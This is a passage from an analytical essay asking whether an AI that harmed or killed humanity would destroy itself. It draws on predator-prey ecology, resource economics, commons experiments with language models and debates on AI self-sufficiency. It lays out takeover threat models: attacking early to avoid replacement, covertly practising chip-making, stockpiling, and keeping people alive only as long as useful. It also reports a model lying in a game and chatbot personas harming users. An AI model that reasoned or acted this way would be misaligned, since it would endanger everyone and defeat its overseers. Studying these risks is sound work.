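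A good planner could still attack too early. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI that expects a newer version to replace it might act urgently without being certain of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could kill everyone today but would then have only a 60% chance of keeping its machines running. If it waits ten years for better robots, that chance rises to 90%, but its developers have a 50% chance of replacing it first. Waiting gives it a 45% chance of surviving (half of 90%), so it does better to attack now, even with a 40% chance that it breaks down after killing the people it needed.

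So the self-defeat argument applies even to a rational superintelligence, which might destroy the life it depends on because every alternative looked worse, and then lose the bet. But in this example everyone dies whatever the outcome of the bet.

### Having a reason to survive

A reason to survive doesn't guarantee survival. Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability, access and persistence as separate conditions for an AI to cause a catastrophe on its own. A highly capable system could still lack control of the power stations, or have no way to keep them working.

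The theorem doesn't close this gap. Turner and colleagues write that the agents in question would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". In the three-room example, the agent could stay in a room forever because the model included rooms that last forever. A real machine would need electricity, spare parts and something to install those parts.

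## Predators and parasites that use up their victims

Ecologists have watched predators eat the last of their prey and then starve. According to the self-defeat argument, a superintelligence would meet the same outcome, so it helps to know when this happens in nature and what prevents it. The comparison fits dependence for supply best. It also fits dependence for upkeep and learning, though more loosely, because there too living beings are a means to something else. It does not apply to dependence of content, because a single-celled predator presumably has no final goal that the extinction of its prey could frustrate.

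### A predator with and without other food

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed the standard model of predators and prey in the 1920s. NIMBioS's *PREDATOR-PREY DYNAMICS*, a teaching page, lists its simplifying assumptions. Prey multiply exponentially when there are no predators, the two species move around at random, and a predator never gets full. The model also assumes that predators starve without this particular prey instead of switching to another. That assumption matters most here, and a small change to the model lets us relax it:

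dN/dt = aN − bNP

dP/dt = P(eN + s − m − cP)

N is the number of prey and P the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. The prey multiply at rate *a*. Predators kill them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet (the product NP) and on how deadly a meeting is (*b*). The predators' growth rate rises by eN from eating prey and by *s* from other food, and falls by *m* from ordinary deaths and by cP from crowding. Lotka and Volterra's version leaves out *s* and *c*.

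This example uses the invented values a = 1, b = 0.1, e = 0.02, m = 0.3 and c = 0.02. In the first case there is no other food, so s = 0. The number of prey holds steady when a = bP, which requires 10 predators. The number of predators holds steady when eN = m + cP. With 10 predators, m + cP is 0.5, so there must be 25 prey. If both species start at other numbers, they swing above and below these values and gradually settle there. The predators never finish off the prey because they die faster than they breed whenever prey are scarce, which gives the prey time to recover.

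Now let s = 0.6. The predators can live without prey, and crowding stops their growth at (0.6 − 0.3)/0.02 = 15. But the prey can withstand only 10 predators. With 15, the prey's growth rate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the prey decline towards zero while the 15 predators survive.

| Growth from other food (*s*) | Prey | Predators | Predators if the prey vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
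| 0.4 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The other food removes the check on the predators, which was hunger when prey ran short. Even at s = 0.2, when the predators would still die out without the prey, they have already reduced the prey from 25 to 15. If something similar were true of an AI and the people it exploited, those people would be in trouble well before the AI could manage without them.

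The predator doesn't destroy itself in either case, because it needs the prey only when s = 0 and wipes them out only when s = 0.6. The two versions of Mink, the chatbot that either caged people or replaced them, differ in the same way.

### Gause's test tubes

Real predators can do worse than the model predicts. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause tested Lotka and Volterra's theory on two single-celled organisms. *Didinium nasutum* eats *Paramecium caudatum* and needs a fresh one about every three hours. It attacks whatever it bumps into rather than pursuing its prey.

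Gause put five *Paramecium* in a small tube of oat broth and added three *Didinium* two days later. The predators multiplied, ate all the prey, and died. He repeated this many times, sometimes in a large vessel containing hundreds of thousands of organisms, and varied how long the prey had been growing before he added the predators. The result was always the same. Even when he kept replenishing the bacteria that *Paramecium* eat, both species disappeared, leaving only the bacteria.

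The theory failed because it assumes that predators breed less when food is short. *Didinium* kept dividing as the prey ran out, so its numbers rose while the individuals got smaller. When Gause put three of them in a medium with no prey, he found an average of 7.1 a day later, all small but still able to attack.

He then tried broth with a sediment where *Paramecium* could hide and *Didinium* couldn't follow. In some tubes the predators ate the exposed prey and starved, after which the hidden prey came out and multiplied, but this didn't happen reliably. When Gause checked 30 tubes after two days, the predators had eaten all the prey in four, and the other 26 still contained both species. In another experiment, the predators had died out in eight of 25 tubes after six days, leaving only prey.

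Gause produced the repeated cycles that the theory predicted when he added one predator and one prey every third day. He later produced cycles without these additions by using less destructive predators, two species of *Paramecium* that eat yeast, though he had to control their death rate artificially.

These experiments are good evidence that an exploiter can destroy the thing it lives on and die as a result. In the eight tubes, the predators died out soon enough for some of the prey to survive. A superintelligence that needed people might also leave survivors, if some people were out of its reach and it broke down before it found them. But this would require it to be bad at finding people and to have no substitute for them.

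### Huffaker's oranges

Huffaker (1958), in *Experimental studies on predation*, kept a predator and its prey alive together for longer without giving the prey a permanent hiding place. He used a mite that feeds on oranges and a second mite that eats the first. He arranged oranges and rubber balls on trays, covered part of each orange to limit the food, and varied how hard it was for the mites to move between oranges. In the simpler arrangements, the prey multiplied once, the predators multiplied after them, and then the predators died out. The prey also died out or came close to it.

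The most complex tray had 120 oranges, each with only a twentieth of its surface exposed. Barriers of petroleum jelly slowed both kinds of mite. Huffaker also put up small wooden posts and turned on a fan, so that the prey, but not the predators, could launch themselves on silk threads and drift to new oranges. Prey kept starting new colonies that the predators took a while to find, and the two species went through three booms before the predators ate too many of the prey. Huffaker concluded that predation was "not necessarily self-annihilative" if the environment was adequate.

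In a later experiment, Huffaker and his colleagues spread the food over three wire shelves in a cabinet. The two species coexisted for 490 days, until a disease ended the experiment. But when the researchers tripled the food, the predators overexploited the prey every time, at the end of the prey's first crash. The extra food apparently led to more predators, which could search the whole cabinet before the prey recovered.

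The same thing can happen outdoors. Huffaker and Kennett (1956), in *Experimental studies on predation*, an earlier paper in the same series, studied mites on Californian strawberry plants. The plants protected the prey best when few prey were left, and both the predator and prey populations rose and fell fairly regularly without dying out.

Distance, barriers and hiding places delayed extinction by making these predators less effective. None of the predators held back to save prey for later. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at getting past such obstacles, so it might use people up sooner if it needed them and showed as little restraint as the mites.

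### Evolving towards extinction

Gause's predators destroyed themselves within days, but a species can also do this over many generations through natural selection. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, call this evolutionary suicide: a viable population adapts in a way that leaves it unable to persist.

Natural selection can drive a species to extinction because it favours individuals that do better than their neighbours, even if what they do is bad for everyone. Suppose 100 animals share a pasture, and one of them grazes so hard that it gets an extra unit of food but does three units of damage, which all 100 share equally. That animal ends up 0.97 units ahead, and each of the others loses 0.03. If its offspring inherit the habit, they will tend to outbreed the rest. Once all 100 graze this way, each gains one unit and loses three.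 An even greedier animal would still have an advantage over its neighbours, so the grazing can get harder until the pasture fails and they all starve. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) compares such situations to the tragedy of the commons.

Gyllenberg explains how mathematicians work out whether a species is heading this way. They choose a trait, such as how much food an animal collects or how far it exposes itself to predators (Vitale and Kisdi, 2018), and imagine a few mutants that differ in that trait from the rest of the population. They then calculate how fast the mutants' descendants would multiply in the conditions the ordinary members have created. If the long-run growth rate is positive, the mutants can spread and possibly take over. Repeating the calculation shows which way selection will push the trait.

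In Gyllenberg's example, a thriving population and extinction are both stable outcomes at first. Selection pushes the trait towards a critical value, beyond which only extinction is stable. The population therefore collapses suddenly from fairly high numbers instead of declining gradually.

Competing AI systems could ruin something they all needed in much the same way, even if each was very good at getting what it wanted. Each system might foresee the collapse and still do worse by holding back alone. This would answer one objection to the self-defeat argument, that a capable planner wouldn't destroy what it depends on. A singleton couldn't be ruined this way because it would have no rivals. How far natural selection would operate among AIs is a separate question.

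Parvinen and Dieckmann describe demonstrations of evolutionary suicide in mathematical models, which show that the process is possible but not how often real species die of it. The demonstrations also give little reason to expect the exploiters to fail early. If the collapse is as sudden as in Gyllenberg's example, the exploiters could do well until shortly before the end, by which time they would have done most of the damage.

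### How deadly a parasite can afford to be

A parasite that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread to another. Biologists call the harm that a parasite does to its host its virulence, and they often explain it as a trade-off with transmission. A simple version of the theory uses R₀, the average number of new hosts that one infected host will infect when nobody else has the disease:

R₀ = βS / (μ + α + γ)

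Here S is the number of hosts that could catch the disease, and β is how readily it passes to each of them. The denominator is the total rate at which infections end because hosts die of other causes (μ), die of the parasite (α, its virulence) or recover (γ).

If harming the host brought no advantage, R₀ would be highest with α at zero. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often spreads more easily and does more damage, so β rises with α. Suppose β is proportional to the square root of α, and μ + γ is 0.1 per day. R₀ is then highest when α is also 0.1. A strain that kills hosts at four times this rate infects 20% fewer new hosts because its current hosts die too soon, and a strain that kills at a quarter of the rate infects 20% fewer because it spreads too slowly. The strain with the highest R₀ kills half of the hosts it infects.

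The classic example is the myxoma virus, which Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits. It killed more than 99% of infected rabbits at first, but within a few years somewhat milder strains had become the most common. Mosquitoes pick up the virus by biting infected skin, so a rabbit that lived for three weeks could pass it on for longer than one that died in less than two. The mildest strains also spread poorly because they left less virus in the skin. Meanwhile, the rabbits evolved some resistance.

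The most common strains of the virus still killed roughly 70% to 95% of laboratory rabbits, which had no such resistance, so it is wrong to conclude, as people sometimes do, that parasites become harmless. If something that preyed on people became milder to the same extent, it would still kill most of its victims. The virus became milder only because it had many strains and less deadly ones outcompeted the deadliest. A single superintelligence would have no milder competitor to replace it.

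### AI personas as parasites

Some writers have applied the trade-off to existing AI systems. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners seemed to have fallen under the influence of a chatbot. The typical user reported that a persona had "awakened" in ChatGPT, began posting its manifestos, and eventually let it write nearly all their comments. Many of these personas wrote obsessively about spirals, so Lopez called them Spiral Personas. Users also spread "seeds" (prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots) and "spores" (files that let a particular persona continue elsewhere).

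Lopez called a persona parasitic when it harmed its user, and judged that most of the personas did, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Full psychosis was uncommon. The effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asked what parasite biology would predict about these personas. He argued that the parasite is not the persona itself but the pattern of information that gets copied between people and models, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A friendly persona, even a sincere one, could therefore be part of a pattern that does a lot of harm. He expected the amount of harm to depend on how the pattern spreads:

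| Route of spread | What the pattern needs from the user | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with a chatbot | To keep coming back for weeks or months | Lower, perhaps even a benefit |
| Posts that recruit other users | To function long enough to post | Higher |
| Text that ends up in the training data of later models | To upload it once | Potentially highest |
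| Messages between AI systems | Nothing, once people no longer pass the messages on | No selection against harming people |

In its private relationship with a user, a persona would lose the user's attention if it put them in hospital. The effect of harm on recruitment is less clear, because a visibly unwell person is less persuasive but a public breakdown attracts attention. Douglas was unsure whether patterns spreading only between AIs would become harmful to people, but he argued that selection would no longer prevent it. The other food in the predator-prey model has a similar effect, because in both cases the exploiter's success stops depending on the victim's condition.

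He also predicted that the patterns would adapt within months if AI companies tried to suppress them, and that different strains would specialise in different routes by late 2026. He would count it against the theory if the personas still looked much the same by then, or if individual personas commonly used several routes.

The evidence so far is thin. Lopez collected the cases by hand from people who posted publicly, which is a poor way to measure how common the phenomenon is and probably misses many quiet, harmless relationships. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives a very similar account and adds little independent support. One commenter on Lopez's essay argued that users might be misguided altruists who believed they were helping a sentient being, and asked for more about their beliefs. Lopez replied that willing hosts can still have parasites, and compared them to an ant that feels happy while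 a fungus controls it. This is a fair reply about the definition, but it isn't evidence that the pattern spreads because of selection.

Lopez traced most cases to one model, GPT-4o, and saw the phenomenon decline in August 2025, when OpenAI retired that model (the company brought it back within days after users protested). People who kept following the phenomenon later reported that activity had fallen by half or more. If much of the behaviour came from how OpenAI trained one model, the company's product decisions may explain the rise and fall better than competition between strains does. Douglas himself lists people's control over training and platforms as a reason his predictions might fail.

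So these personas are weak evidence about superintelligence. They show that something can spread by using people without wanting to harm them, perhaps without wanting anything, but not that it must become gentler to last.

### What natural predators can't do

Douglas also points out that "Biological parasites don't strategise." Neither do *Didinium* or mites, but a superintelligence is by definition good at planning. A *Didinium* that could plan would have several ways to avoid starving in Gause's tubes.

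A planner could count the remaining prey and stop eating before they were gone. Whether it would have reason to do so depends partly on how much it values the future. It could also look for the prey hidden in the sediment, stirring it up if necessary. Gause warned that even shaking the tube might destroy this refuge.

An AI could also stockpile fuel, spare parts and recorded data before it harmed anyone. Gause's predators had no reserve except their own bodies, which they used up by dividing into smaller and smaller individuals. The AI might also shut down most of its machines and wait, much as some microbes survive hard times as dormant cysts, though Gause never saw his *Didinium* form them. Survivors in hiding would then have to outlast the AI's stockpile.

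The biggest difference is that a planner could deliberately change what it depends on. A natural predator may switch to other available prey, but it can't decide to invent a new food. In the model, *s* is fixed, but an AI could work to increase it before turning on people, for example by building robots to replace its technicians.

These differences mostly make self-defeat less likely, but one makes it more likely. Natural predators descend from a long line of ancestors that didn't run out of food. A new superintelligence would have no such history, and might be wrong about what it could do without. It might discover only after an attack that its robots couldn't make some crucial part. Gause could set up another tube when a population died, but an AI that destroyed the only people able to repair it might not get a second attempt. Its mistake wouldn't necessarily help those people either.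 In the four tubes where *Didinium* ate all the *Paramecium* despite the refuge, the predators ran out of food too late to save their prey.

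## When a planner has reason to use up its source

Gause's predators ate the last of their prey because they couldn't foresee what would follow. A planner can foresee the consequences and still have reason to use up its source. Resource economists have shown that an owner with perfect foresight and sole control of a herd can have good reason to kill every animal in it.

### Clark's rule

In 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark worked out how many animals a profit-seeking owner should keep. Suppose the herd grows logistically, meaning that it grows by a steady percentage while it is small and more slowly as it approaches K, the largest number its surroundings can support. With N animals, the growth in a year is

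F(N) = rN(1 − N/K)

where *r* is the growth rate of a small herd. Growth is greatest when the herd is at K/2, and the owner can then take rK/4 animals every year without shrinking it.

The largest harvest usually isn't the most profitable plan, because the owner can also sell some of the breeding animals and invest the money. Suppose that catching an animal costs nothing and that they all sell for the same price. Keeping one more animal adds r(1 − 2N/K) animals to the yearly growth. Selling it brings in a yearly return of *d* times its price. Here *d* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent values later benefits less than present ones. A profit-seeking owner sets it at whatever money can earn elsewhere. The owner should keep selling until the two amounts are equal, which leaves a herd of

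N\* = (K/2)(1 − d/r)

If *d* is at least as large as *r*, the formula gives zero or less, and the most profitable plan is to sell every animal.

The table works this out for an owner who starts with 1,000 animals, each worth 1, where K = 1,000 and r = 5%.

| Discount rate | Animals kept | Harvest per year | Yearly return on the animals sold at the start | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
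| 1% | 400 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| 4% | 100 | 4.5 | 36 | 40.5 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At 10% interest, the owner sells the whole herd and earns 100 a year from the proceeds, while the herd could yield at most 12.5 a year. Keeping 500 animals and investing the price of the other 500 would earn only 62.5.

The science writer Jeremy Cherfas describes the choice as whether to milk the stock or mine it. In *The price of whales how quickly we forget*, he sums up Clark's point as "money multiplies faster than whales". An owner who mines the herd destroys its source of animals but doesn't defeat itself, because it wanted the animals only for the money.

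### What protects the last animals

Clark's formula assumes that the last animal is as easy to catch as the first. Usually it is harder, because hunters have to search longer when few animals are left. Suppose an animal sells for 1 and costs 200/N to catch, where N is the number of animals left. The cost is 0.2 when there are 1,000 animals but reaches the sale price when there are 200, so nobody hunts below that number. An owner with a discount rate of 10% would now keep about 290 animals instead of none. The owner keeps more than 200 because each animal left in the herd makes the others cheaper to catch.

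Rising costs don't always save a species. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, concluded that extinction depends on whether the smallest population that can survive is larger than the smallest that can be profitably exploited. If 50 whales are too few to recover but hunters can still make money when there are 40, the species may die out even if the hunters eventually stop.

Clark's result also depends on the price staying the same however many animals the owner sells. If a large harvest would lower the price, the owner has reason to spread the killing over many years, which gives the herd time to breed. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, allowed for benefits that don't rise in proportion to the harvest. They found that when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is the best plan only if the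 initial stock is small. Sinn (1982) changed one assumption about harvesting in a well-known earlier model and found that even a very slow-growing species should survive. So a high discount rate makes extinction profitable in the simplest model, but other plausible models can reverse the result.

According to Sports Illustrated's *When a Race Breathes No More* (1970), whalers killed almost 30,000 blue whales in the peak year of 1930–31. By 1970, estimates of the number left ranged from 600 to 3,000, even though hunting them had been illegal since 1965. The magazine complained that whalers could have had a far larger harvest every year if they had let the stocks recover. This is consistent with Clark, because a larger harvest can still be worth less than the interest on the money from killing the whales sooner. *Economics of Environment*, a University of Houston radio script, imagines a company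 that killed every blue whale in 1960 and says the company would later have earned more in interest than from continued hunting.

No company owned all the whales, though. Fleets from several countries competed for them, and a captain who spared a whale might have left it for someone else to catch. So it is hard to tell how much of the slaughter was the kind of investment decision Clark described and how much was due to competition.

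### When the owner is an AI

Nobody has tested Clark's rule on a superintelligence, so applying it to one is reasoning by analogy. If an AI valued living things only as a means to something else, it would compare them with other uses of the same matter and energy. Suppose its factories could build more factories, doubling their number every year. A living thing would then be worth keeping only if it were about as productive as the factories. Human populations take decades to double, so people would fall far short of that standard, though yeast might meet it.

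Clark's model leaves out the other uses a planner may have for the space animals live in. A whaling company has no other use for the sea, but an AI might want to cover a forest or a city with solar panels. Still, factories can't keep doubling forever on a finite planet, and an AI that cared as much about the distant future as about the present might want some living things once growth had slowed. But it could prepare for that by keeping a small breeding population, which would not protect anyone outside it.

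The rule also has to change if the AI wants people's work, because employing a technician doesn't use the technician up. The AI would then compare the value of the technician's work with the value of the food, land and energy needed to keep the technician alive.

An AI might have a high discount rate even without better investments, because it is impatient or expects to lose control. A 7% yearly chance that its developers will replace it has roughly the same effect on its plans as adding seven percentage points to the discount rate. An owner who sells the herd for either reason and spends the money may end up with nothing. Although this looks more like self-defeat, the owner succeeded by the standard it used when it made the choice, because it foresaw the outcome and preferred to have the benefits early.

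The comparison changes if living beings are the only source of what the AI values for its own sake. An AI that wants real people to talk to can't sell them and invest the proceeds, because nothing it could buy would give it what it wants. A rapidly growing machine industry is then useful only for helping to keep people alive and talking. If such an AI were patient and secure, it would conserve its source.

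A planner can conserve a source without protecting the individuals in it. The owner with a discount rate of 1% conserves the herd, but starts by killing 600 of the 1,000 animals and then kills another 12 every year. An AI that wanted conversation would have less reason to kill anyone, but it might still keep only as many people as it could use.

### When several harvesters share one source

Several harvesters who share a stock may destroy it, even if each would have conserved it as the sole owner. They have the same problem as the animals on the overgrazed pasture, but they can foresee the collapse.

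*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can avoid using up a shared resource, using a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The other two versions apply the same mathematics to sheep grazing on a pasture and factories polluting a river.

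A run counted as a survival if the resource lasted 12 months. Because the resource doubles monthly, even a fairly impatient owner should be able to make it last that long. Of the 15 models, GPT-4o did best, surviving in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 46.7%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Several of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month of every run.

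These models are now old, and later ones have done better in the same game. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishing version and found that DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for all 12 months in every run, while GPT-4o-mini emptied it in the first month. But when they rewrote the game so that the agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house, GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had failed at fishing succeeded. The mathematics was the same, so an inability to solve the problem can't fully explain the original failures.

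More recent models still fail in harder versions. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model played households that didn't generate enough electricity to get through the night and could draw on a shared reserve. The reserve grew logistically, like Clark's herd. The copies couldn't communicate. Each was told to keep its own electricity running and warned that heavy use could reduce later supply for the whole group.

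When the households needed no more than the reserve could replace, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. When the households needed 20% more, the models could still have preserved the reserve by cutting some use, but they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Asking for more reasoning helped Gemini considerably but didn't help the other two.

This is a small example of real self-defeat, since the households used up something they still needed. But they didn't suffer for it until late in the game, with between 93% and 99% of the electricity they had to get from the outside grid coming in the second half.

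### What kept the stock alive

Talking helped the agents avoid overfishing. When Piatti and colleagues stopped the better models from communicating, overuse rose by 22%. In most of their conversations, the agents had agreed on limits at or below what the lake could sustain. Agents could also persuade others to fish less. Curvo and colleagues put one copy of GPT-4o-mini in a group with four copies of DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o-mini overfished at first but cut its catch after the others objected, and the fish stock survived. With three or four copies of GPT-4o-mini in the group, the stock collapsed in every run, usually before any advice could help.

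Talk is less useful if agents don't keep their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a fishing game in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would catch nothing and then caught five fish. It had calculated that the total catch would stay within the lake's limit of nine, so the lie didn't harm the lake. But a similar lie could push the catch over the limit if the agent calculated less carefully or if two agents lied at once.

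A reminder about consequences helped even more reliably. When Piatti and colleagues told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, the average survival time rose by four months. With the same reminder, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months in the 2025 replication. The reminder gave the agents no new incentive to hold back, which suggests that many of them had failed to think through the effects of taking too much.

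Agents can also coordinate without talking. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of instructing agents in GovSim. Agents that tried to predict one another had a total gain of 207. The total was 400 when each agent instead worked out a fair division from the situation they could all see and took the share for its own role.

The balance of power among agents also affected whether a shared pool lasted. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubled after each round, up to the same maximum. In one version, all four had equal power. In another, three "peasants" could take up to $30 each, and then a "king" could take any amount of the rest. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

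| Model playing all four roles | Equal power | With a king |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% |

Each condition had only five runs, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the drop is large. The drop is also hard to explain as a rational choice. Agents earned a third of whatever they took plus a quarter of whatever everyone left. If the peasants took nothing, a king who emptied a full pool would earn $40 once, while one who left it alone would earn $30 every round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about 96% of what was available, and the pool lasted one round. Yet when Borah tested the models' reasoning separately, they chose the sustainable strategy over the immediate grab at least 92% of the time.

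The kings that did best also followed Clark's logic. Borah shows runs in which GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share in the last round. The agents knew how many rounds were left, and the stock had no value to them after the last one.

### Why a singleton would escape this problem

A singleton doesn't have to worry that a rival will take what it leaves. In their electricity game, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a single planner acting for all four households with four households each acting for itself. When each round counted for 95% as much as the one before, the reserve survived in both cases. At 90%, the single planner still preserved it, but the separate households emptied it. The comparison considered only simple, fixed policies, but it isolates the effect of competition because the reserve and the weight on later rounds were the same in both cases.

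Borah's kings weren't singletons, since the peasants took their share first in every round. But in many cases the kings could have kept the pool going and didn't, so having the most power doesn't guarantee good planning. These experiments didn't include the strongest models available in late 2026, and a superintelligence would presumably avoid such simple mistakes.

A singleton also needs to act as a single decision-maker. The four households that drained the reserve were copies of the same model, but each looked after its own supply. A superintelligence that ran as millions of copies, each with its own task and budget, could have the same problem unless something made them all serve one goal.

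With no rivals, a singleton would also have less reason to fear being replaced, so it could be more patient and would be less likely to destroy something it needs by accident or in haste. But having no rivals doesn't make living things a better investment than machines. Clark's owner had no competitors for the herd either, and at a discount rate of 10% it sold every animal.

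## Whether an AI could run and learn without people

Clark's owner could sell the whole herd because the interest on the money was worth more than keeping the animals. An AI running in today's data centres can't get rid of people so easily, because they generate its electricity, repair its machines and make its chips. It also learned most of what it knows from things they wrote.

### The suicide argument

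Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Jeffrey Heninger replied, in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, that both sides can lose a conflict. He argued that if everybody suddenly died in a society like ours, the AI would probably have doomed itself too.

Data centres take their power from a grid that people run, and other people make replacements for the grid's many parts that break. The chips wear out too, after about five to seven years by Heninger's figure. The most advanced ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains in history, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of the necessary skill exists only in the heads of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have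 found it hard to copy.

Heninger grants that an AI might work out how to do all these jobs by itself, but he thinks it couldn't be confident of running the whole supply chain until it had tried. If it killed everyone first, it would be risking its future on untested skills. Better robot hands would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have fully capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

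The AI could practise before it attacked. Heninger replies that people would notice, since it is much easier to tell that an AI is making chips or running its own power grid than that it is lying about its goals. But noticing helps only if people object. A company might ask an AI to run a chip factory to save money, and the AI could then practise with everyone watching. The imagined AI in Live Science's *We’re the best servants anyone could dream of* even gets people to build more power stations and chips for it, and to dig up rare earth minerals because mining is too messy for robots, while they believe it was all their own idea.

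A superintelligence could also force or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned their jobs. Heninger thinks this would be hard because the AI would need all of the relevant people, and a small, hand-picked group is much easier to win over. He may be overestimating the difficulty, since the same people already cooperate to supply AI companies because they are paid, without agreeing on much else. An AI that had enough money, or controlled a company, could order chips like any other customer.

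The argument works only if the AI cares whether it survives. Heninger points out that the usual story, in which an AI kills everyone to gain power, assumes the AI has long-term goals, which would also give it a reason to survive. He isn't sure that AI systems will have such goals, though a system without them would have less reason to kill everyone. But he adds that some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI might do the same.

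Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticised the essay in a comment on the AI Impacts page. He wrote that an AI seeking power would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many. He didn't think the essay helped to answer it, because Heninger hadn't tried to imagine how he would solve these problems if he were the AI. Byrnes thought that someone who did would notice obvious ways to reduce many of them.

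When Heninger's essay *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI) appeared on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested several ways an AI might avoid that fate. One proposed that it might control a fraction of today's population with implants, find a much simpler way to make its hardware, or have enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest. The same reader expected the fastest and least resource-intensive route to independence to involve keeping some people around, possibly for several generations.

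Heninger's figure for chips may also leave more time than it seems to. Suppose that half of an AI's chips fail every six years and it can't make new ones. After 30 years, one chip in 32 would still work, or about 310,000 if it started with ten million. If it could get by with that many, it would have decades to learn to make chips. It might also settle for worse chips. Human manufacturers chose their methods partly to keep costs down, but an AI with no competitors could use a very slow process if the equipment was easier to build.

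Electricity is more urgent, because a grid without operators would probably fail within days or weeks. An AI could prepare for this with its own solar panels and batteries, and a few robots to collect more panels and chips from empty buildings. It would then not need the grid, but the robots would have to repair one another with whatever parts they found.

### What self-sufficiency takes

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She defines it as a system of AIs and their chips, robots and industry that could keep making more copies of the AIs indefinitely without people.

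Such systems would first have to stay switched on. Robots would need to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and to repair and eventually replace whatever wore out. At first, the AIs might fit more copies of themselves onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. When they ran out of improvements, making more copies would require them to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power stations for the chips.

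If the AIs kept growing, they would exhaust some materials and sources of power and have to find others. Cotra adds that they might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. She thinks dealing with these problems would eventually take them far beyond human science and technology.

Survival alone requires much less than Cotra's definition does. An AI whose robots could maintain a few thousand chips and slowly replace them would outlast humanity even if it never grew. So some time before an AI met Cotra's definition, it might be able to kill everyone without dooming itself.

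But being able to do all this work isn't enough if people are still doing it. Cotra gives the example of AI systems that could operate robots to build and maintain power stations, in a world where people still do these jobs. If everyone died, the systems might struggle to build the robots before the grid failed. She doesn't expect a long delay between AI being able to do the work and actually doing it, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work once they could. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold them back by more than a couple of years.

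Proposals for machine industry in space suggest that chips would be among the hardest things to make. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a plan to build up manufacturing on the Moon through six generations of equipment over an estimated few decades. The first generation makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Plastics and simple fabrics come later, and only the sixth generation makes all of its own electronics. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) estimates that an off-Earth industry run mostly by machines would take several decades to a century to build, and might depend heavily on Earth's economy for most of that time.

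An AI on Earth would have an easier task, since it could take over existing mines and factories, but it would have to keep them working. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, still lists energy, materials, equipment and maintenance as essential constraints.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), she debated this with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and other robots. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

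In Lee's experience, robots take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, reliability and the human labour involved made them less profitable than they looked. Even if a working prototype could do everything a person can, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

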